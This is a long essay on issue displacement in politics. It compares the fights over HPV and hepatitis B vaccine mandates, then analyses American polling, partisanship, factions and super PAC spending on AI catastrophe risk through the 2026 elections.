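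| | Hepatitis B vaccine | HPV vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| First recommended for general use | 1990s, for boys and girls | 2006, for girls aged 11 and 12 |
| Main route to school requirements | Public-health boards | Bills in state legislatures |
| Coverage reported by Kahan | About 90% of children | Full course: 33% of girls, 7% of boys |

Merck, the manufacturer of the HPV vaccine, asked the government for fast-track approval, which was available only for girls because the urgent risk was cervical cancer. It then paid for a national campaign to make the vaccine compulsory for school entry. Kahan and Landrum (2017), in *A Tale of Two Vaccines—and Their Science Communication Environments*, suggest that Merck was hurrying to dominate the market before a competitor's vaccine won approval.

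Merck's allies made the conflict worse. The company funded lobbying by Women in Government, a group that religious conservatives associated with sex education and abortion rights. It also gave money to Rick Perry, the conservative governor of Texas, who ordered schools to require the vaccine. The Texas legislature overturned the order before anyone received a dose under it. Merck abandoned its campaign in 2007, after reporters revealed these payments. Dozens of states considered a mandate in those years, but only Virginia passed one, after Merck had agreed to open a factory there.

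Kahan and Landrum think that without the fight over the vaccine, most parents would have heard about it from their children's doctors, whom they had chosen and trusted. Religious conservative groups had publicly said they would not oppose the vaccine's approval if states did not make it compulsory. Because of the fight, parents learned whether people like them were for or against the vaccine before a doctor could explain what it did.

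An experiment by Kahan and colleagues supports part of this. Participants read arguments about the vaccine from fictional public-health experts whose apparent values were close to or far from their own. When the expert who resembled them argued for the side they already leaned towards, and an expert with opposing values argued against it, participants became more divided over the vaccine. When the experts swapped sides, the division disappeared. The result is good evidence that who makes an argument affects how people respond to it, but it can't establish that the real vaccine would have avoided controversy if Merck had been more patient.

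The usual alternative explanation is that a vaccine for 11-year-old girls against a sexually transmitted infection was bound to cause a fight. *Key Insight*, from Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project, calls this incomplete because hepatitis B is also sexually transmitted. But the comparison is less exact than Kahan implies. Hepatitis B also spreads through blood and from mother to baby, and the 1991 national recommendation was for infants, so parents deciding on the vaccine had little reason to think about their child's future sex life.

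Some officials and doctors also had a practical objection to the mandate, which they could hold without belonging to either cultural camp. In interviews summarised in *Barriers and facilitators to HPV vaccination of young women in high-income countries*, an American policymaker and a paediatrician said that school requirements were meant for diseases that spread in classrooms, and HPV does not spread that way.

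Later events give Kahan's argument mixed support. Rhode Island's health department quietly used its existing powers to require the HPV vaccine in 2015, for boys as well as girls. Puerto Rico's health department did the same in 2018, and critics still questioned the vaccine's safety. But *Content analysis of digital media coverage of the human papillomavirus vaccine* classed only 5.6% of the passages it examined as controversy. By 2023 about six in ten American teenagers were up to date with the vaccine, so the early fight delayed its acceptance without preventing it. Waiting for the ordinary process would also have done harm, because the vaccine does nothing for people who have already caught the virus.

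The hepatitis B vaccine has since become a public political issue. Health boards could keep it out of party politics only while politicians left the experts in charge. In September 2025 a federal advisory panel chosen by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., considered changing the vaccine's schedule but postponed the vote (Lee, 2025, *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here's What to Know*). In December the panel voted to stop recommending a dose at birth for every baby. According to Techdirt, the government reduced the wider childhood schedule in January 2026, and a court then suspended the changes. Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule* reports that President Trump signed an order in June recommending fewer vaccines for most children.

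### Routes, messengers and demands

The Army made missile defence a popular issue just after winning the decision to build it, and Merck was not losing either when it took its vaccine to the state legislatures. Schattschneider had expected the losing side to enlarge a conflict, as Bethe and the other defeated advisers tried to do. People with an advantage among specialists can lose it by demanding something visible from the public, such as land or their children's vaccination.

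Some causes don't need a mass audience. In the campaign against the pesticide DDT, about half a dozen scientists organised lawsuits and more than 100 experts testified. *When Outsiders Can Be Effective* credits this legal pressure with forcing the federal government to ban DDT. Courts and health boards suit a cause that needs one decision from an agency, but they are less useful to a cause like the freeze, which needed two governments to change their military plans.

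It also mattered who had spoken about an issue before it reached a mass audience. Residents who objected to Sentinel could use arguments from scientists who had served presidents of both parties. By contrast, the public first heard much of the case for compulsory HPV vaccination from a company that stood to profit and a lobbying group that conservatives distrusted. On climate change, Democratic politicians became the leading advocates. However, having respected early advocates does not guarantee success. Churches and professional bodies backed the freeze, but Reagan still found a popular alternative.

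The newcomers' demands explain more of the outcome. Residents wanted the missiles moved, and moving them made a heavy defence of cities less likely. A similar protest against a data centre might end when the company builds it elsewhere. Freeze supporters wanted to be safer from nuclear war, which left Reagan free to offer safety by other means. Opponents of HPV mandates wanted parents to decide, so public-health officials could have largely satisfied them by offering the vaccine without requiring it. Fewer children would have been vaccinated, but officials could have avoided asking parents to choose a side.

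## How could we tell whether AI catastrophe concerns are being displaced?

The researchers and writers who first worried about an AI catastrophe got money from a few funders, such as the foundation Open Philanthropy. Their concern reached the public in the spring of 2023. On 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

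The statement named a danger but proposed no law. To tell whether another conflict has displaced this concern, we therefore have to look at what people think of the danger and whether the policies they are now fighting over would reduce it.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in September, found that 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). Some of this concern may be temporary, because the poll followed a burst of warnings. That month, a researcher left Anthropic, accusing it of "gambling with our lives", and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading American AI companies to slow down together, as Landymore (2026) recounts in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*.

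People can also be concerned about a disaster they think unlikely. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) discusses a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken in May and June, in which only 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Harm by people could mean anything from an engineered disease to widespread fake videos, so some of those who chose it were probably thinking of something less than a catastrophe.

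In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five random-sample surveys for Our World in Data and found more negative than positive views of AI in all of them. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 9% were more excited than concerned. But people may give that answer because they are worried about jobs or schoolwork rather than extinction, so the question is a poor substitute for one about catastrophe.

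### Four tests

| Test | Question | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Has the concern fallen? | The same question, put to similar samples over several years |
| Rank | Do other AI worries outrank it? | Surveys that make people choose between worries, at more than one date |
| Capture | Does an older division now predict people's positions on it? | Repeated surveys that record party and opinion, and a record of what party leaders said |
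| Policy | Do new laws and campaign promises address something else? | The texts of bills, laws and platforms, sorted by whether they would reduce the risk of catastrophe |

An issue can fall in rank even when just as many people worry about it. Suppose that 45 of 100 voters worry about extinction and 40 worry about losing work to AI. If the numbers two years later are 45 and 70, extinction has dropped from first place to second, but campaigners still have 45 people to mobilise, and one alarming event might be enough to do it. If the numbers are 20 and 40, extinction has also dropped to second place, but campaigners would have to win back 25 people.

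Displacement as Schattschneider described it looks like the first case, because the Slow voters in the earlier example could lose without changing their opinions. A steady level of concern is therefore weak evidence that the concern is politically safe.

### Has the concern fallen?

The longest run of American figures comes from YouGov polls asking how concerned people are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, YouGov (2023) found that 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned. This was just after the open letter and eight weeks before the extinction statement. The figure was 43% when YouGov (2023) repeated the question in November. It fell to 37% in March 2025 and returned to 43% in June, according to YouGov (2025). The June poll had a margin of error of about 4 points, so concern was roughly flat over those two years, and the statement produced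 no lasting rise.

Concern about AI ending humanity has probably risen since 2023. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026, concern went from 42% to 61% among liberals and from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Unless moderates became much less worried, overall concern rose.

However, the gap between YouGov's earlier 43% and Quinnipiac's 73% should not be read as a rise of 30 points. A system can threaten human survival without ending the human race, so more people should agree to Quinnipiac's wording. Quinnipiac also telephones random numbers, while YouGov questions people who have signed up to its panel. Roser left out all polls from opt-in panels because they can be badly biased. They are still useful for following a trend if the bias stays about the same.

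### Do other worries outrank it?

Catastrophe ranks low when pollsters ask people about each worry on a list. In March 2026, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that some kind of technology would end the human race. Far more were concerned about technology's effects on misinformation (84%), privacy (83%) and children's development (79%).

Poll results depend heavily on wording. In an AP-NORC poll that October, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, and slightly fewer than half said it of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). But "human control" is a broad phrase that is easy to agree with, and it may attract people who simply want a doctor to check a computer's diagnosis.

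Unlike the other two polls, Jain's made voters choose between issues. It asked them to name their two most important, and only 6% named AI. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't name AI. About 2% thought extinction likely and did name AI, which is roughly 7% of those who thought it likely. Voters who expected extinction were therefore hardly more likely than other voters to treat AI as a top issue.

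Most of the competition therefore seems to come from outside AI, which fits Schattschneider's warning about bigger and irrelevant competitors. Different worries about AI can also grow at the same time. Between March and June 2025, as concern about extinction rose by 6 points in YouGov's polls, the share very concerned about deepfakes (realistic fake video and audio) rose from 58% to 63%. People can become more worried about one issue without worrying less about another, but a voter who can name only two top issues has to leave others out.

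### Does an older division predict people's positions?

YouGov's figures for liberals and conservatives suggest that capture may have begun. To confirm it, researchers would need to interview the same people more than once, to distinguish people who changed their minds from people who changed parties. They would also need to ask about the danger and the remedy separately, because two voters may be equally afraid of AI but disagree along party lines about whether to stop building it. Even a confirmed party gap could be conflict extension rather than displacement.

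### Do laws and promises address something else?

Researchers who sort laws and promises have to judge them by their likely effects rather than their labels. In September 2026 Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, called for mandatory safeguards and "a comprehensive testing regime", according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Such a regime would address catastrophe if it tested whether a model could escape human control or help somebody build a biological weapon, but not if it tested only for biased hiring decisions. A law that legislators passed for another reason should also count if it would make a catastrophe less likely, just as the suburban protest against missile sites advanced the scientists' case.

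The number of laws on catastrophic risk matters as well as their share of all AI laws. Suppose Congress passes one law on catastrophic risk and no other AI law in one term, then two on catastrophic risk and ten on other AI subjects in the next. The share falls from 100% to 17%, although the number has doubled. A count should also distinguish major laws from minor ones, which Heninger's did not.

### The dispute over distraction

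The best-known argument about attention to AI risk is that concerns about catastrophe displace concerns about present harms. In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. It added that the image of an all-powerful machine suits technology companies, because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating them. Others complained that talk of extinction was drawing attention from biased algorithms, lost jobs and surveillance.

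In *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He accepts that time and money are limited but thinks this is a reason to deal with immediate and long-term risks together. His argument is about how people should divide their attention. Whether talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms is a factual question, and for some time both camps mostly answered it without evidence.

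*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested for this distraction, with hypotheses registered in advance. The 10,800 participants came from the research website Prolific. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. All three took place between February and June 2024.

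In each study, one group saw five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group saw five about immediate harms, a third saw five about benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

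| Effect of the extinction headlines on ratings of | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| | 1–10 | | | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| | 1–10 | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

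Only three of these effects (+0.28, +0.25 and +0.18) remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses. Headlines about extinction made people somewhat more inclined to think AI could cause it. If the headlines affected belief in AI's capacity for immediate harm at all, they strengthened it.

In Study 2, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less (−0.42), which is some evidence of displacement. After the correction, the p-value was 0.051, just over the usual cut-off of 0.05. Study 3, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one chosen at random, found a small, statistically insignificant effect in the opposite direction. The Study 2 result was probably chance, though a slight distraction effect remains possible.

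### The reverse question

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of catastrophe weakens concern about present harms. Displacement of AI catastrophe concern would be the reverse effect, in which jobs, children or party loyalty displace concern about catastrophe. Their main finding can't settle whether this happens, because those issues could displace concern about catastrophe even if talk of catastrophe doesn't weaken concern about present harms.

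The group that saw headlines about immediate harms is more useful, because its members also rated existential risks. If they rated those risks lower than the control group did, news about present harms would be weakening belief in catastrophe. The article plots the group's ratings but gives no coefficient for this comparison, though another researcher could calculate it from the public data. Even a clear result would apply only to the kinds of harm in the headlines, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, not to a party leader's attack or an appeal to beat China.

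The experiments do provide a baseline for how the public ranked these concerns. Participants in Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They expected both to have about the same impact, which is surprising because existential harms include human extinction. Catastrophe already ranked below immediate harms with the public in 2024, so its low rank in 2026 doesn't show that newer worries overtook it. Concern about catastrophe was more prominent among legislators, journalists and donors, so it could have lost more ground with them.

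### Time, space and money

An experiment of this kind leaves out the competition that matters most in politics, which is for limited time, attention and money. A participant can rate both extinction and job losses nine out of ten, but a Senate committee with one free afternoon has to choose the subject of its hearing, an editor has to choose a lead story, and a foundation that funds one group has less money for others. Participants also gave their ratings straight after reading five headlines on one subject, whereas voters hear about many subjects for months.

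Search data from 2023 offer some evidence on this wider competition, though again about whether catastrophe displaced other concerns. After that spring's warnings, Google searches for critics of present-day AI harms and for their organisations mostly held steady or rose, while searches about extinction fell back. When searches about extinction were high relative to general interest in AI, there were somewhat fewer about copyright and more about the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased systems. Searches on most other subjects showed no clear change.

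Funding also continued. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, its largest grant to the group up to then. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. None of this is strong evidence against displacement, because interest in every aspect of AI was growing quickly, and an issue could get more money and attention even as its share of the total fell.

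The clearest sign of crowding out came from the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, which had a fixed number of places on its agenda. Three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle harms in those areas. Congress can't hand work to other bodies as easily when its own calendar is full.

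## Is AI becoming a party issue in the United States?

AI is becoming a party issue in the United States, but more on some questions than others. Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans think it is developing too fast. The parties disagree much more about whether President Trump is handling it well, and their opinions of some AI companies have begun to diverge. A Republican can fear advanced AI, admire OpenAI and trust Trump to control the technology, so it is hard to infer one of these attitudes from a poll about another.

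The table lists recent results from the narrowest party gap to the widest. Pew asked about worry and trust in two surveys, which Anderson and Bishop compare in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). The other figures come from a survey of 1,330 citizens reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, the AP-NORC poll reported in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), and *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters.

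| Respondents who | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 point | Anderson and Bishop |
| Put safety ahead of innovation | September 2026 | 80% | 73% | 7 points | *Trump and AI* |
| Trust the US to regulate AI effectively | March 2025 | 36% | 54% | 18 points | Anderson and Bishop |
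| Think AI is developing too fast | September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 points | Labow |
| Think the government has done too little to regulate AI | February–March 2026 | 77% | 53% | 24 points | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | September 2026 | 4% | 40% | 36 points | *Trump and AI* |
| Think Kamala Harris would have regulated AI better than Trump | February–March 2026 | 73% | 8% | 65 points | Annenberg Public Policy Center |

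The gap is generally wider when a question brings in the government, and widest when it names Trump.

### Worry about AI

In 2023 about 59% of Republicans felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 46% of Democrats. By June 2025 Republican concern had fallen and Democratic concern had risen, leaving the parties nearly level. Both trends may well continue and leave Democrats more concerned, so the near-tie in 2025 is weak evidence of a lasting consensus.

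The 22-point gap on AI's speed is consistent with Democrats having since become the more worried party, but it doesn't confirm this because AP-NORC asked a different question from Pew. YouGov's figures on human extinction are better evidence because they track the same worry over time. By that measure, concern about AI catastrophe has grown among liberals since 2023 and has not fallen much among conservatives.

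Trump's return to the White House may have reassured Republicans, who tend to feel better about the country when their party governs it. But many people also used a chatbot for the first time between Pew's 2023 and 2025 surveys, and the surveys can't separate these explanations.

The parties agree most about broad goals. Labow reports that similar shares of each party consider it highly important to keep AI under human control, protect workers and promote innovation. They differ more over environmental harm and competition with other countries. As with the environment in 1990, people are agreeing to a goal before hearing what they would have to give up to reach it.

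### Opinions of AI companies

The reputations of some AI companies have quickly become partisan. In 2024 OpenAI's score in the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of well-known companies, was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. By May 2026 the gap was 12 points, according to Axios. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X have also widened. John Gerzema, who heads The Harris Poll, says that large technology companies leaned left in its surveys for a decade and that the AI companies, except Anthropic, have now moved right.

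Anthropic's gap was only 1 point, which is surprising because earlier in 2026 the company had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons. If Republicans had copied the administration's opinion, the company's reputation among them should have suffered. Perhaps many had not heard of the dispute, or sided with Anthropic. People can also like a company's products and know little about its politics, so the result is only weak evidence about support for AI safety.

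The same poll found that 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats had a more positive opinion of AI than a year earlier. These figures include anyone who went from hating AI to disliking it, so they don't measure how many people in each party like AI.

### Trust in the government

Trust in regulators depends heavily on who is in power. In March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI, while only 36% trusted the United States to do so. Only a third of Republicans trusted the EU. A Democrat who wants strict rules may therefore oppose a bill that lets the Trump administration write them.

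The Annenberg researchers emphasise that AI divides people less than other subjects do. They asked whether Harris, who lost the 2024 election, would have done a better or worse job than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 22% of each party said she would have done about the same, compared with 7% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans on immigration. The gap between the parties was also narrowest on AI, at 65 points, against 75 or 76 on immigration, inflation and the economy. That is still a large gap, so answers split heavily by party even on AI when the question named two politicians.

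Republicans are less sure about Trump's handling of AI than about his performance as president. *Trump and AI* found that 77% of them approved of his performance overall, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI, and 42% were not sure. Only 28% thought he put safety ahead of innovation, while 73% put safety first themselves, so at least 45% of Republicans want safety first without believing that Trump does.

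These people resemble the Right-Slow voters in the electorate of 100. They disagree with Trump, their party's leader, on the question, and many may not know it yet. They could adopt his position if he took a clearer stand, or they could give other Republicans a reason to depart from it.

Neither party has a secure advantage on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that a YouGov poll from the same month found that likely voters trusted Democrats more. Democrats may be ahead among people who vote, but the AP-NORC result suggests that many Americans don't yet associate AI with a party.

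### Ideology and perceived risk

An experiment in seven countries gives some reason to think that opinions about AI rules need not follow left-right lines. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in December 2025, including 2,012 Americans. In their conjoint experiment, people chose between pairs of invented proposals with varying features, and the researchers used those choices to estimate how much each feature mattered.

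Each proposal favoured either safety or innovation, put either governments or companies in charge, and worked at either the national or the international level. People chose proposals that favoured safety 12 percentage points more often than those that favoured innovation, an effect about four times as large as that of either other feature. The preference for safety was stronger among people who thought AI was risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally, but it did not differ significantly with left–right ideology.

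This is good evidence that a preference for safety does not come automatically with a left-wing outlook, but weaker evidence about American parties. The analysis of ideology combined people from all seven countries, including China and India, and measured where they placed themselves on a left–right scale, not whether they were Democrats or Republicans. The proposals also concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, with no mention of a permanent loss of human control.

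The experiment described the proposals without party labels, so it measured what people prefer when no politician has told them which side to take. Party cues could change those preferences, and a real campaign would supply many of them.

### What Republican leaders want

Trump has promoted the AI industry throughout his second term. In July 2025 he signed executive orders on AI at a summit called "Winning the AI Race". *AI is powering Trump's economy, but American voters are getting worried* (Niquette and Cook, 2025) reports that by that December he was vowing to do everything he could for the technology as voters were starting to doubt it. TechRadar's *SuperPACs are funneling millions of dollars into pro-AI candidates* quotes him warning that communities that reject data centres will end up "backwards and poor". When AI executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, he objected that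 China would gain an advantage.

Yet on 29 September 2026 Trump also joined AI companies in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. (The administration now calls all AI "Super Intelligence".) Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

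The accord makes it harder to describe Republicans as simply opposed to AI safety, since a Republican can now support outside audits without breaking with Trump. But its commitments are voluntary, so it leaves open how far the government should regulate, which is the question that divides the parties most. The parties' early agreement on climate broke down over the same question.

Vice President JD Vance, a likely candidate for president in 2028, supports the AI industry but distrusts its largest companies. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes his view that heavy regulation would help China and let big companies shut out smaller rivals. When AI executives asked for government oversight in September 2026, Vance said it felt like a "Trojan horse". This argument lets a populist oppose both AI regulation and big technology companies.

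Vance may have trouble keeping that position in a general election. In December, Transformer, the AI policy publication that ran Stokel-Walker's guide, published a poll for its 2028 series and reported in the headline that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. But Vance would first have to win Republican primaries, and Republicans are less likely than other voters to think AI is moving too fast.

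Other Republicans have already moved away from Trump on AI. Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, has been among the loudest supporters of state regulation, according to Mills and Curi. In summer 2026, Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and his Democratic colleague Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the safety and transparency of advanced AI. In 2025, all but one senator voted to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from Trump's main tax and spending bill. A Republican voter who follows party cues can therefore find one for nearly any position on AI.

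### What Democratic leaders want

Democrats who may run for president in 2028 have been talking about technology more often. The research firm Upswing counted nearly 30,000 posts on X by 21 of them and 3,868 press releases by the 16 who hold office, all published between 1 January and 15 October 2026. Mentions of technology nearly quadrupled in the posts and nearly tripled in the releases. By October, only jobs and the economy came up more often in the releases.

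Upswing did the count for Reset Tech, a non-profit that campaigns for technology regulation, and included no Republicans. The count is also weak evidence of attention to catastrophe, because the mentions were most concentrated on data centres and on banning phones in schools. A candidate could have contributed heavily to the increase without ever discussing the loss of human control. Under the policy test, most of this attention to AI does nothing for the older concern about catastrophe.

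Some Democrats have also taken up that concern. *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (Curi, 2026) describes the party's presidential hopefuls seizing on alarm about AI safety that September, with Governor Gavin Newsom of California issuing an executive order while Washington was deadlocked. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan in November, wants a cabinet-level agency for AI and a ban on superintelligence. During the campaign he called AI the most important issue and tied it to jobs and the cost of living. This looks more like conflict extension than displacement, because the newer worries helped build support for a demand aimed at the original danger.

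### Factions that cut across the parties

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, sorts American AI politics into six groups. Three of them spent money on the 2026 elections, mainly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates.

| Faction | Aim | Main election groups | Main funders |
|---|---|---|---|
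| Tech Right | Light regulation under one federal law | Leading the Future | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), and OpenAI president Greg Brockman with his wife, Anna ($25 million) |
| AI Safety | Binding rules on advanced AI, with support from both parties | Public First | Anthropic ($40 million to an affiliated non-profit), its chief executive and some of its researchers |
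| AI Populists | Make AI companies' money a political liability and make Democrats the party that stands up to it | Guardrails Alliance, Tomorrow Together | AI-industry employees, teachers' unions and Democratic donors |

The other three factions had no super PACs. AI Ethics influences policy but spends nothing on elections, and the Pragmatists work on the wording of bills. MAGA Populists are Trump supporters who distrust big technology companies, and they include many voters who have turned against data centres. They agree with AI Populists about data centres and with much of the AI Safety faction about the companies, but they vote for Trump's party, and he promotes both the data centres and the companies.

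The AI Safety and AI Populist groups want different things from the parties. Public First wants both parties to adopt AI safety, so it has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. The AI Populists would prefer that one party own the issue. In Schattschneider's terms, they are trying to attach it to a parallel cleavage. If they succeed, Public First will find it harder to persuade Republicans.

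Leading the Future also has an arm for each party. It mainly wants federal preemption, a national rule that would override state laws on the same subject, and it needs votes from both parties to get it. The two largest networks were therefore both trying to keep AI from dividing the parties, although they wanted opposite laws.

### What the super PACs bought

Gage, using Transformer's tracker, puts total spending at $72.3 million by 6 November, with $27.9 million from the Tech Right and $44.4 million from the AI Safety and AI Populist groups. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports a higher estimate of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, from a tracker run by the writer Molly White.

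Donations were far larger. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and groups that do not disclose their donors. Some of that money remains unspent, and some could never have gone to candidates. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) notes that Anthropic gave millions to Public First's non-profit on condition that none of it be spent on elections.

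*Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that the networks' television and online advertisements mostly avoided the subject of AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future's Democratic arm promoted a Utah candidate as someone who had "fought back against MAGA". In Texas, an ad from an AI super PAC praised a Republican as a "MAGA warrior".

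These ads appealed to the division between the parties in order to settle a dispute about AI. Voters who saw them learned nothing about the candidates' views on AI but were reminded of a conflict that many of them already cared about more. This is close to the flank attack that Schattschneider described, except that both sides of the AI dispute paid for such ads.

The largest single contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on advanced AI. Leading the Future, the industry's network, spent more than $8.1 million to oppose him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's network helped defeat Bores but didn't get an opponent of the law nominated. The result can't have depended on party loyalty, because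 every candidate was a Democrat.

After that, the industry became cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future entered three such races and lost them all. It spent the most on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Stan puts that spending at $4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, puts it at nearly $4.1 million.

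### Backing safety candidates in both parties

The Democrats Public First backed won, including Manny Rutinel in Colorado and Scott Wiener in California, who had each sponsored a major state AI bill. Most of the Republicans it backed lost. Gage lists defeats in two districts in Texas, one in Alabama and one in Florida. Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska was the exception.

In Florida's 25th district, Public First backed the Republican, Scott Singer, while Leading the Future, the industry network, backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won. Anyone who voted Democratic there because they saw the Democrats as the party of AI regulation was voting for the industry network's preferred candidate. In 2026, a candidate's party was still an unreliable guide to which AI groups were funding them.

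The AI Populists' record looks perfect. All six candidates that Tomorrow Together targeted lost, as did all five that the Guardrails Alliance targeted. Both groups targeted Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio, so ten candidates lost in total. Nine were Republicans, and the other was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles.

Republicans were losing across the country for other reasons. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and won control of both houses of Congress. In a survey by Ipsos (2026) just after the election, 32% of adults approved of Trump's performance as president, 25% of his handling of the economy and 21% of his handling of their cost of living. Even if AI money had made no difference, Public First's Democrats would probably have won, its Republicans would mostly have lost, and the AI Populists' targets would have done badly.

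A fair test would compare the candidates these groups supported with similar candidates they ignored. Suppose Republicans in comparable districts lost 6 points of the vote between 2024 and 2026. If the Republicans whom Public First backed also lost 6 points, its money probably achieved nothing. If they lost only 3 points, the money may have helped them, even if they were all defeated and a list of winners would therefore show no effect.

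The lists have other problems. Groups choose their races, and a group that supports candidates in safe seats will have a high success rate whatever it does. White's race-by-race figures show that Public First spent $960,000 on Rhett Marques of Alabama and $263,000 on Ricketts in their primaries. Both men won their nominations, so Public First had already achieved its aim in those primaries before one of them lost in November.

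### Did AI decide votes?

In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) cites the exit polls and local votes against data centres as proof that candidates who promised rules on AI won. The figure shows that AI and data centres now matter to many voters, but not that they changed how people voted.

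The question combined two subjects, so it counted voters who cared only about a nearby data centre. It also let people call any number of issues important, whereas few voters named AI when Jain's poll limited them to two. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire points out that AI was not on Gallup's list of the most important issues in mid-2026 and had played no part in the 2024 election.

Most voters would have supported the same party if nobody had mentioned AI. In a hypothetical group of 100 voters, 56 call AI a major factor in their vote. Of those, 53 vote as they would have anyway, two switch from the Republicans to the Democrats, and one switches the other way. The Democrats gain one vote and the Republicans lose one, so the Democratic margin improves by two points. That shift would decide few races except very close ones. Only repeated interviews with the same voters could measure the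 switching.

### The new Congress

The election may make AI more partisan even if AI had little to do with the result. The parties' division over race also began with an election that changed who sat in the Senate, years before most voters noticed. Most of the Democrats Public First backed will be in the new Congress when it meets in January 2027, but most of the Republicans it backed will not. It is hard to know how much this matters, because some of the defeated Republicans may have had no strong views on AI.

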